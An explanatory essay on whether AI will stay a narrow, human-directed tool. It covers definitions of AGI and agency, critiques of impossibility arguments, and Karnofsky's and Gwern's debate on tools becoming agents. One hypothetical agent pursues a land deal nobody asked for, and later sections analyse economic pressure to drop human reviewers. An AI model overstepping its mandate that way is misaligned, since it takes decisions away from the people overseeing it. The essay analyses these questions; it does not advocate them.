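# Could AI remain a tool and never become general? The assumption and its use in long-run and climate scenarios

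## What it means for AI to remain a tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks people normally need thought to do, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or playing chess. For most of the field's history each system did one such task, but large language models, trained on very large amounts of text and best known as chatbots, do many. Several companies say they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Anyone who writes about the economy, society or the climate decades ahead has to make an assumption about whether these companies will succeed. The tool assumption is that they will not, and that AI in 2050 or 2100 will still do what people direct it to do, much as a spreadsheet or a weather model does now.

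It looks like one statement, but it contains three:

- a ceiling on generality: no AI becomes an AGI;
- a limit on independent action: AI stays confined to tasks that people direct;
- permanence: the ceiling and the limit both last for the whole period in question, whether that is ten years or seventy-five.

These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence can refute one without refuting the others. Rehak (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Real Sustainability*, wrote that narrow AI (AI that is competent in one domain or a few related ones) "cannot change domains or set its own goals; it is a tool", and he classed every system of the time, including language models, as narrow. His description combines a claim about generality (changing domains) with one about independent action (setting goals). The claim about domains has held up poorly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing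 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate even ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, as able to work across several domains, though that rating has no bearing on the claim about goals.

### Forecast, scenario or silence

The tool assumption can be a forecast or a scenario, and a critic has to know which is meant. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future that planners use to test their plans, and it carries no probability unless one is stated. Planners can reasonably ask whether a sea wall would still be affordable if AI never got past answering questions, even if they think that outcome unlikely. An argument that AGI is probable therefore does not refute a scenario without AGI, though it does count against relying on that scenario alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How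 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn readers not to confuse possible catastrophes with established forecasts, and the same warning applies to futures in which AI changes little.

The assumption is harder to argue with when nobody has written it down. A model of growth and emissions to 2100 may extend past productivity trends and have no variable for AI. Its builders may have no view about AGI, but by extending the trends they have assumed that nothing, including AGI, will break them. They may also have left out the modest gains that ordinary AI tools could bring, so omitting AI from a model is not quite the same as assuming it will remain a tool.

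### Four combinations, in one flooded city

Mitigation reduces greenhouse gas emissions, while adaptation reduces the harm from the climate change that occurs. A city that prepares for floods is adapting, and it could use very different kinds of AI to do so.

AI systems range from narrow to general, and they can be either reactive systems or agents. A reactive system responds to an input or request but does not start or sustain a course of action. An agent receives a goal, then chooses and carries out a series of actions towards it.

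| | Reactive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A flood map on request | Automatic control of the flood gates |
| **General** | Answers to any planning question on request | A system that plans, procures and manages the defences |

The map is the easy case. An official enters a rainfall figure, the system shades the streets that would flood, and there it ends.

A flood gate that shuts whenever the river passes three metres follows a fixed rule, as a thermostat does. Engineers call such condition-action designs reactive (Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). An older textbook definition counts anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them as an agent, which would include the thermostat, as *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out. The flood-gate controller in the table does more than follow a rule. The city gives it the goal of keeping the low-lying districts dry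 through a storm at the least pumping cost, and over the next thirty-six hours it chooses which basins to empty first and when to close and reopen the barrier. It is still not general, since it could not, for example, draft a letter to the residents.

The question-answering system covers far more subjects but only answers questions. Planners can ask it which streets to evacuate, how to finance a wall or what the drainage law permits. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky coined the term "tool AI" for systems like this, which return information or a result on request and leave the choice of action to a person. The person does have to make that choice, though. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system with only a text interface still has influence when people rely on its recommendations. Planners who adopt every answer without reading it are no longer really making the decision.

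The city tells the AI manager to keep expected flood losses below a given figure until 2060. The manager surveys the river, commissions designs, buys pumps, negotiates with contractors, and moves money between projects when a winter is wet.

The tool assumption permits the map and forbids the manager. On the remaining two cases its parts come apart. The gate controller leaves the ceiling on generality intact and breaches the limit on independent action, at least if choosing the steps counts as a breach. An answering system good enough to match people across nearly all cognitive work would be an AGI, and so would break the ceiling without taking a single action in the world. (The manager, for its part, need not be an AGI. Broad competence some way short of the human level, plus permission to spend money, might be enough for the job, if not for doing it well.)

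Real systems are scattered over the same grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score AI systems separately for autonomy and for generality, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to software | 3 | 3 |

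These are two researchers' judgements, and a 3 for generality is two steps short of "fully general". But the order suggests that a more general system need not be more autonomous, since the most autonomous of the four is a car that can only drive and the least autonomous is a chatbot that can discuss almost anything. A language model's autonomy depends largely on the memory, permissions and software that people connect to it, so Sienicki and Sienicki hold that nobody can infer its autonomy from its generality alone.

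### Who starts a task and who chooses its steps

"Tasks that people direct" can mean tasks that people start and set the goal for, or tasks in which people also direct each step. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to get a city's pumping stations ready for winter. The agent then goes through the maintenance logs, ranks the stations by risk, orders two new pumps and books a contractor. The engineer directed this task only in the first sense, because nobody directed the steps.

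*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines underspecification as the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. Its example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and takes the notes. With WebGPT, a language model that can browse the web, the user names a topic and the system does some of the searching. A person starts the work in both cases, but WebGPT carries out many of the steps that the user would otherwise do.

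Companies also define an agent by its control over the steps of a task. Lassiter and Bent quote two such definitions, though they find that the term still has no standard definition after some fifty years in computer science. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Its rival Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. ("Tools" here are software functions that a model can call, such as a web search, which is a separate matter from whether the AI is itself a tool.) Neither definition requires the system to come up with the task. A stricter 1995 definition by Wooldridge and Jennings, quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), requires agents to take the initiative as well as respond to events.

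A defender of the tool assumption can argue that AI does only what people direct as long as a human launches every agent. This keeps the wording of the assumption but weakens it, because an agent may form its own goals over a long series of steps. For example, an agent managing a city's pumping stations may calculate that they will not cope unless the city stores water upstream. It may then start negotiating with a farmer for the land, though no one at city hall asked for that project. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes self-direction as generating one's own goals and one's own means, but the two are hard to tell apart in a task that runs for months. Only the stricter reading, in which people also choose or approve the actions, meaningfully limits independent action.

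*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision. Developers could, for example, make the pump agent wait for a signature before every purchase. Evidence that a model can run unattended therefore does not show that people will let it.

Some writers object to describing AI as an agent at all. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reserves agency for beings that act with forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on themselves, and concludes that AI is a tool that should stay under human control. She may well be right about what a mind is, but this makes little difference in the pump example, since the supplier receives the order whether or not the system that placed it had intentions.

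### Has AGI already arrived?

Whether AI has so far stayed short of generality depends on where the threshold is set. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human cognition based on a century of mental testing, and gives each a weight of 10%. An AI that passes everything scores 100% and counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, so by this definition AGI had not arrived. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information.

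*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The paper considers increasingly strong tiers of evidence, much as we do when we judge another person's intelligence. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California lists conversation and basic literacy as the first tier, olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning as the second, and revolutionary scientific discovery as the third. Leading language models already meet the first two tiers, and Chen and colleagues do not think general intelligence requires the third.

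The two papers would disagree even about the same system, so better models in the months between them cannot fully explain the disagreement. A system with full marks in nine of the ten abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and they would not call it AGI. Johnson's list for the lower two tiers does not include lasting memory, so the same system would qualify by that standard.

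Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested a single claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim held only under the one based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and it could not be judged under the economic family without evidence on how far AI replaces labour. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the tally is only illustrative.

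OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in a way that is awkward for the tool assumption, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This makes independent action a requirement for generality. A system that only answered questions would not qualify even if it surpassed every living expert, so someone could truthfully say that AGI had not arrived long after AI had stopped being limited in generality. The definition at the top avoids this problem because it covers nearly all cognitive work and doesn't mention autonomy. It is close to the wording used by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A date or probability for "AGI" is of little use unless the reader knows which definition its author used.

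### Three reasons it might hold

AI might remain a tool because AGI is impossible, because progress stalls before reaching it, or because people decline to build it. Each reason needs its own evidence and supports different parts of the assumption.

Showing that AI could never become general requires an argument that covers every machine anyone could build. A list of what today's models get wrong is not enough, because the next design may get those things right. The argument must also concern performance. A proof that computers cannot be conscious, for instance, would leave open whether an unconscious computer could do nearly all cognitive work. Even a sound argument would limit only how general AI could become, not how much it could do without a human operator. Waymo's cars already handle traffic without a driver, and they are nowhere near general.

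A stall, or plateau, is a lasting slowdown in the growth of AI capability before AGI. To show one, a researcher would want to see slower gains on several measures at once, using tests where models still have plenty of room to improve, since a score can't rise above 100% even if AI keeps getting better. It is just as important to find a cause that will persist, such as a shortage of data, chips, electricity or money. One disappointing year would not be enough evidence. In a stall, agents would keep their existing abilities and stay about as independent as they were, and people could keep handing them more work.

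Refusal is the most flexible of the three, since people can decline generality, independence or both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers limiting what a system can affect, removing its goal-directedness, or keeping its intelligence narrow. The essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that humanity can get almost everything it wants from controllable tools, without AGI. This is a reason to refuse, but it isn't evidence that people will. Such evidence would consist of laws, treaties or commercial decisions that bind every group able to build general or independent systems, with some way of checking compliance. These commitments would also have to hold despite what Chan and colleagues describe as significant economic and military incentives to make systems more agentic.

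The reasons AI might remain a tool differ most in how permanent they are. A stall can end and a later government can repeal a ban, so an assumption that relies on either has some chance of failing each year. If that chance were 1%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the assumption would hold for ten years with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 with probability 0.99⁷⁴, or about 48%. At 2% a year, the chance of it holding until 2100 would be about 22%. The assumption is therefore much safer in a plan for 2035 than in a climate scenario for 2100. The yearly risk is zero only if AGI is impossible, in which case the length of the period doesn't matter.

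## Arguments that general machine intelligence is impossible

People have been offering reasons to believe that AGI is impossible since the early decades of computing, and two older arguments still come up.

One argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It shows that any consistent set of rules that a computer could follow, if it covers basic arithmetic, leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. The philosopher John Lucas (in 1961) and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so her mind cannot be a set of such rules and no computer can match it. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows the rules are consistent. She would have no way of knowing that about rules complicated enough to reproduce her own reasoning, especially since people often hold inconsistent beliefs. It is also hard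 to see why the statement would matter at work, since an engineer can design a bridge without being able to prove it.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on having a body, being in a situation and sensing what matters in it, and that nobody can write this down as explicit rules. He was largely right about the programs of his day, which consisted of explicit rules. The standard reply is that nobody has to write rules for a neural network, because training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Dreyfus found a serious problem with one method, but he didn't prove that every method must fail.

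### Can anyone model a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their publisher describes the core argument as unchanged in the second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). A reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length technical case against imminent, world-ending AI and chose this book.

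Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, lays the argument out step by step. (He is a computer scientist at Smith's own university.) It has four premises:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, and this takes a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
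4. Mathematics rules out any such model of a complex system.

It follows that nobody can engineer a machine as intelligent as a person, let alone a more intelligent one.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They mean, among other things, that averaging over time or over many cases loses information that matters, and that what happens next depends on more of the system's history than the last step or two. Conversation is complex in this sense, since what a customer means by "the usual" depends on what she ordered last spring. Turbulent water is another example, and they count it among the simplest complex systems.

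The first premise does little to rule out general machine intelligence. As Rapaport points out, it refers to the functions of the brain, and something other than a brain might carry those out.

Whether the second premise is obvious depends on how "complex" is defined. Landgrebe and Smith also describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to make predictions reliable enough for technology. If that is part of the definition, premise 4 is automatically true, but calling the brain complex assumes what they set out to prove. If "complex" only means dependent on history and hard to average, the brain surely qualifies, but premise 4 needs its own proof. Rapaport adds that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on this point contradicts them, because it describes complex systems as algorithmic.

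Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in the strict sense, and they give the halting problem as an example. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, because supposing that one exists leads to a contradiction. No later discovery can get around a proof of that kind. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, only statements that complex systems don't suit "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open unknown types. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and answer that the missing mathematics would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, including Feynman and Heisenberg, ruled it out. But that is an appeal to authority, and no one before Newton could have described calculus either.

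People may be able to build a system even without a full mathematical model of it. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that can't be fully analysed mathematically include steam engines and computers, and people build both. Developers also train language models without an equation that predicts what the models will write.

The book also argues against settling for approximations because their results "will deviate exponentially from reality". This does happen in weather forecasting, where small errors in today's measurements grow until a detailed forecast is useless after about two weeks. But a system that can keep correcting itself does not need to be right about the distant future. A three-day weather forecast is often good enough to get people out of a valley before it floods, and the forecaster starts again the next morning with new measurements.

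Premise 3 matters most for the tool assumption and is probably the weakest. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour from emulating it. Simulating means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, while emulating means using the same procedure, perhaps down to the same internal data. A pocket calculator simulates a clerk doing long multiplication but does not emulate one. There is also no generic human brain to copy, and human abilities vary, so an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

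Landgrebe and Smith would not accept the calculator as a fair example, since arithmetic follows strict rules and most human work does not. For an AGI that takes over complex tasks in natural surroundings, they write, "inexact predictions are insufficient". They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which people are not. Rapaport suggests asking whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not whether they have none. The demand for exactness would also rule out human action, because the world is just as complex for people, and they cope with it using partial knowledge and rough guesses.

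Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language are easier to check. They regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and argued that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a neural network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. Their book came out in the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. By July 2023, Rapaport had written that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it. Landgrebe now relies on the same distinction. According to *Show Notes for Episode 3*, the notes to a podcast interview with him, he holds that language models absorb surface regularities and produce persuasive language without grasping meaning in open contexts. That may be so, but it is a different claim from the one about replies, which are mostly what a customer asking for help cares about.

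Some of the book could still be right. Landgrebe and Smith sometimes write as if an AGI would have to reproduce a particular person, down to the contribution of individual cells. That may well be permanently impossible, but it is not what companies mean when they say they are building AGI.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a second argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant nearly everything that Landgrebe and Smith deny, including that thinking is a form of computation, so some program exists that behaves as people do. But they argue that nobody can find that program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

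They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in perfect conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors and no bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

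Here s is a situation, written as a string of n ones and zeros. B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those a human might show in situation s, so picking at random succeeds at a rate of |B_s|/|B|. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which she has to beat chance. It can be small but must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She needs to succeed only with a probability δ(n) that meets the same condition.

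This is a very low bar. Suppose a situation consists of 20 yes/no facts and the only behaviours are "yes" and "no", one of them human-like. A program that guessed at random would behave like a person 50% of the time. A margin of 1/n above chance would be acceptable, where n is the number of facts. Here that is five percentage points, so a program that behaved like a person 55% of the time would pass.

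The result, which they name the Ingenia Theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. No method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The distinction matters a great deal as situations get richer. At n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, which a laptop does in an instant. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰. (Strictly, the authors prove that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other notoriously hard problems, which almost no computer scientist expects.)

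The proof works by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a stream of examples, each a string x with a one-bit label y. It is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than chance. Although these two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable.

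Suppose that Dr Ingenia did have a fast learning method. She could feed it the stream, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour. She would run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. If the best program did clearly better than a coin flip, she would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". She would almost always be right, so she would have quickly solved a problem that has no quick solution. She therefore cannot have such a method.

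### What the proof assumes about the data

In that last step, the examples no longer have to be about people. The theorem therefore requires Dr Ingenia's method to succeed on every source of data from which a computer can efficiently generate samples.

Counting the possible rules shows why that is so much to ask. Imagine an official who decides whether to evacuate a street using 20 yes/no facts, such as whether the river is above three metres and whether the tide is coming in. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about 1.05 million. A rule must give a yes or a no for each combination, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Suppose that a learner has seen the right answer for half of the combinations. For any combination it hasn't seen, exactly half of the rules that fit those answers say "evacuate" and half say "stay", so the learner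 has learned nothing about that combination from half a million examples.

The problem is much easier if the rule has some structure. If the learner knows that the decision depends on only one of the 20 facts, there are only 40 possible rules, two for each fact, because a fact being true could mean either leave or stay. After 15 random examples, the chance that any wrong rule still fits is about one in a thousand. Real evacuation decisions are more complicated, but they also have structure. Several facts matter far more than the rest, and a higher river never makes it safer to stay.

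This count simplifies the theorem. In the "perfect" case, a short program generates the data, whereas most of those 2^1,048,576 rules have no short program. But a learner may not be able to find a program just because it is short. There are about 2^1,000 programs that are 1,000 bits long. Several thousand examples would usually be enough to rule out nearly all the wrong ones, but nobody could ever check them all. Encryption depends on this difficulty. A short program with a secret key produces output that looks random to anyone without the key.

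The argument therefore depends on whether human behaviour is more like the evacuation rule or more like encrypted text. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues never address this. In their informal account, the data are what people do in situations, but in the formal proof, the same symbol stands for any source of data that a computer can sample from efficiently. A learning method might work well on human behaviour and still fail on other sources of this kind.

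He replaces "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and every step still holds. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is impossible, though neural networks have done it since 2012. It would also show that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is impossible. There must therefore be an error in the step from the mathematics to the conclusion about AGI.

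On his account, the mistake is to treat the worst case as the actual case. A class of problems can be hard in general and still contain many easy ones. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they look at have the statistical regularities of natural images. Learning methods also have built-in leanings, called inductive biases. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless on scrambled pixels.

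Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their idealised conditions can only make the problem easier, so real engineers face a harder one. This would be true if clean data were the only change, but they also let the data come from anywhere. That removes the regularities a real learner relies on, and may have made their problem far harder than the real one. Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem gives no lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI.

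Iris van Rooij commented on the distribution in a 2023 social media post, the year before the paper's journal publication. According to Guerzhoy, both the post and the paper imply that the data are not arbitrary because they must come from a source that a computer can sample efficiently. He replies that this restriction excludes very little. A source that produced ungrammatical gibberish no human would utter could still satisfy it.

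In their 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues apply their result to perception and language as well as to the whole mind, but they mean perception in an unlimited range of situations. Sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories is a much smaller task, and they could also defend their result on that ground. But the proof doesn't use this difference, so it can't explain why one task is learnable and the other isn't.

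Repairing the proof would require either a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, or a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers people who carry out algorithms, for instance by encrypting messages with a secret key. A learner without the key would fail, but so would any person without it. People who carry out long calculations also usually write down the intermediate steps, which gives a learner much more to learn from.

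Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved AGI by learning inevitable, and he doesn't claim that it is feasible. Their point about inevitability holds up well, because anyone who says that AGI is bound to arrive needs a method that is bound to find it, and no one has shown that they have one. But AGI could be possible without being inevitable.

Van Rooij and colleagues also offer an explanation for why AI systems seem so capable if the theorem is true. They call the systems "decoys", which look human in loose tests but not in rigorous ones, and they say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Some tests have overstated a system's abilities. Applied as a general rule, though, the explanation is very difficult to refute, because whenever a system passes a test, the pass is taken to show only that the test was too easy.

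### Imitating people and doing their work

Even if someone repaired the theorem, and no machine could ever learn to behave as people do, it would still be unclear what that would mean for jobs.

Success in AI-by-Learning means doing something a human might do in the same situation. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that its developers thought a human player would have chosen about once in ten thousand games. That move, one of the best known of the match, would come close to failing by this standard. A program could also become more human-like but less useful, for example by copying an engineer's arithmetic mistakes.

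Van Rooij and colleagues quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, on the field's two goals. One was "getting computers to be smart and do smart things" so that people wouldn't have to. The other was to simulate people in order to find out how they work. Their paper is mainly about the second goal, and they want psychologists to stop treating AI systems as models of the mind. A system can still draw up a sound drainage plan even if it is a very poor model of the mind.

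Developers can also train a system on checks of its output, without knowing what a human would have done. An engineer can calculate whether a wall will hold, a programmer can run the code, and a proof checker can verify each step of a proof. Someone could restate the theorem with "output that does the job" in place of "human-like behaviour", but the difficulty about data would return. The restated theorem would show only that no learner can master every conceivable job, including jobs whose right answers look random, which nobody is employed to do.

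The gap is narrower in some occupations than in others. A negotiator has to anticipate what people will do, and a nurse may comfort a patient partly by being another person. If machines could not come close to human behaviour, work of this kind might stay with people for good. That would be a real but partial limit on AI. People could keep all of this work and AI could still do most of the engineering, accounting, programming and research. If it did, a forecast of growth or emissions that had assumed otherwise would be badly wrong.

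Landgrebe and Smith do argue that machines would fail at the tasks themselves, and not only at resembling people. Their case depends on the claim that such tasks need exact prediction, but people do them without it. A successful argument would have to name some work that people do, show that it involves a problem no machine we could build can solve, and explain how a human brain solves it.

Van Rooij and colleagues can answer the last part, because they say that the brain's program is hard to find, not that it is hard to run. But evolution found it without a plan or a theory of the mind. That took hundreds of millions of years, which is no guide to how long engineers will need, but it shows that the search can succeed. The present arguments therefore don't justify setting the yearly chance of AGI to zero.

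## Karnofsky's tool AI proposal and the argument that tools become agents

Even if general machine intelligence is possible, people might build it to only give advice. Holden Karnofsky proposed this in 2012, when he was helping to run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors and was assessing the Singularity Institute. The institute was a research group that expected AGI to be catastrophic unless its builders first learned how to give it safe goals. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the group's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly supported. One of his complaints was that its researchers simply assumed an AGI would be an agent.

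A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, quotes that complaint at length. Its main example is Google Maps. As Karnofsky understood it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, but doesn't drive the car. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the screen, and the program has no goal that it could advance by tricking her.

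Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by using a data set D to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. For a route planner, D is the map and the traffic reports, and P might be the time saved. A tool then displays A, with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well, while an agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent.

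Karnofsky meant this to apply to AGI as well as to maps. His "tool-AGI" would be as general as any other AGI but would leave any action to people.

### Is software naturally a tool?

Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of AGI because practically all software could already run as a tool, and usually did. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its top answers with a score for each. Software also kept surpassing people at new tasks while still working this way. He also had an intuition, though he said he was not highly confident in it, that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them, both of which come before acting.

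Karnofsky also expected the objection that AGI would have to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program would inevitably be an agent. He doubted both claims, arguing that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He pointed out that most software acts without asking for approval. Computers move data around in memory, cars correct their own skids, and factory robots move their own arms. People tend to think of software as making suggestions because the programs they notice are the ones with a screen.

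This is a good reply to the claim that software usually works as a tool, but a weaker one to the claim that it can. An engineer could make a car display its skid correction and wait for approval, but the car would leave the road before the driver responded. So Karnofsky was probably right that developers can build most software as a tool, but whether they will depends on how much is lost by waiting for approval.

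Google Maps isn't a perfect example of a tool either. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow its directions that the directions change the traffic. He also says that Google is doubtless running constant experiments on users to get them to use the product more. Taken as a whole, the company's system tries things, measures the effect on millions of drivers and adjusts, which is roughly what an agent does. But each driver still decides where to turn, which is what Karnofsky cared about.

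A more awkward problem, which several commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* observed, is that anyone with a tool-AGI could easily turn it into an agent. The design doesn't prevent this, so whether the system remains a tool depends on the people who hold copies of it.

### The economic argument: what a human reviewer costs

The best-known reason to expect tools to become agents is that people are slow. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose software takes 30 seconds to assess an insurance claim and a person takes another 30 seconds to approve it. Making the software ten times faster cuts the total from 60 seconds to 33. Even infinitely fast software would leave the person's 30 seconds, so the process can never run more than twice as fast.

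When the person and the software each take 30 seconds, removing the person saves half the time. Once the software is ten times faster, removing her saves 30 seconds out of 33, or 91%. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and an employer gains more by removing her.

There is also her salary. If the insurer's system makes 1,000 decisions a day and she spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 hours, which is a full working day without lunch. If she checks only 1% of them, it takes five minutes. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

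At $40 an hour, each review costs about 33 cents, so checking only 1% saves about $330 a day. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. Reviewing a decision is worth the money if

p × c × L > w,

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss from a wrong decision and w is the cost of the review. Suppose that she catches half of all errors:

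| Chance of error | Loss from an error | Expected loss avoided per review | Worth 33 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | 5 cents | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $50 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | 5 cents | No |

An insurer paying small claims should probably let the system approve them without human review, but a hospital setting drug doses should keep its reviewer, at least until the system becomes far more reliable.

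Reviewers also add errors, which the calculation so far leaves out. If the reviewer overturns one sound decision in 2,000, and this does as much harm as the mistakes she catches, her work has no net benefit at the error rate in the table's first two rows. Gwern says this happened in "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team. At first, the people chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, they mostly picked from its suggestions. From around 2007, the people increasingly lost games by making mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

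He makes a similar point about airline pilots, since human error now causes most accidents. That statistic is weak evidence by itself because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented. Chess is also unusually well suited to automation because everyone agrees on what winning means, the program can practise without hurting anyone, and a bad move creates no legal liability.

Checking 1% of decisions also catches some failures much better than others. If a faulty update makes a tenth of all decisions wrong, ten random checks have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one mistake on the first day. If the fault affects one decision in 1,000, the same checks will find a mistake on about one day in a hundred. Some failures are over before anyone checks. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising,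 since a high-speed trading firm couldn't have many people in the loop and stay profitable.

Liability affects the result because the firm that saves the money doesn't always pay for the mistakes. Suppose that a review costs 33 cents, an error costs $2,000, one decision in 1,000 is wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Each review prevents an expected loss of $1, so society is better off with the reviewer. A firm that is liable for all of the damage will keep her, but one that is liable for only a tenth gains just 10 cents from each review and will drop her. A law that requires a person to approve each decision is blunter, because no firm that obeys it can save money by dropping the reviewer.

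Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. That seems right for work that involves many quick decisions, but is much less convincing for work with few. A city may choose a sea wall design once in a generation, and a month of human review would add almost nothing to the cost or the delay.

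An insurer that reviews only 10 of every 1,000 claims is not using its AI as a tool, even if it can say there is a "human in the loop", because the system decides the other 990 itself. Reviewing all 1,000 for 30 seconds each might not help much either, if the reviewer has started approving everything by mid-afternoon.

### The learning argument: choosing data and computations

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, which would matter even if reviewers worked for free. His argument, which he calls a trivial proof, is that an agent can always choose to only communicate, and then it works as a tool. So the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, and it does better wherever acting helps. As he says, this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. A real agent may not have learned that yet, and there may be nothing to gain from acting.

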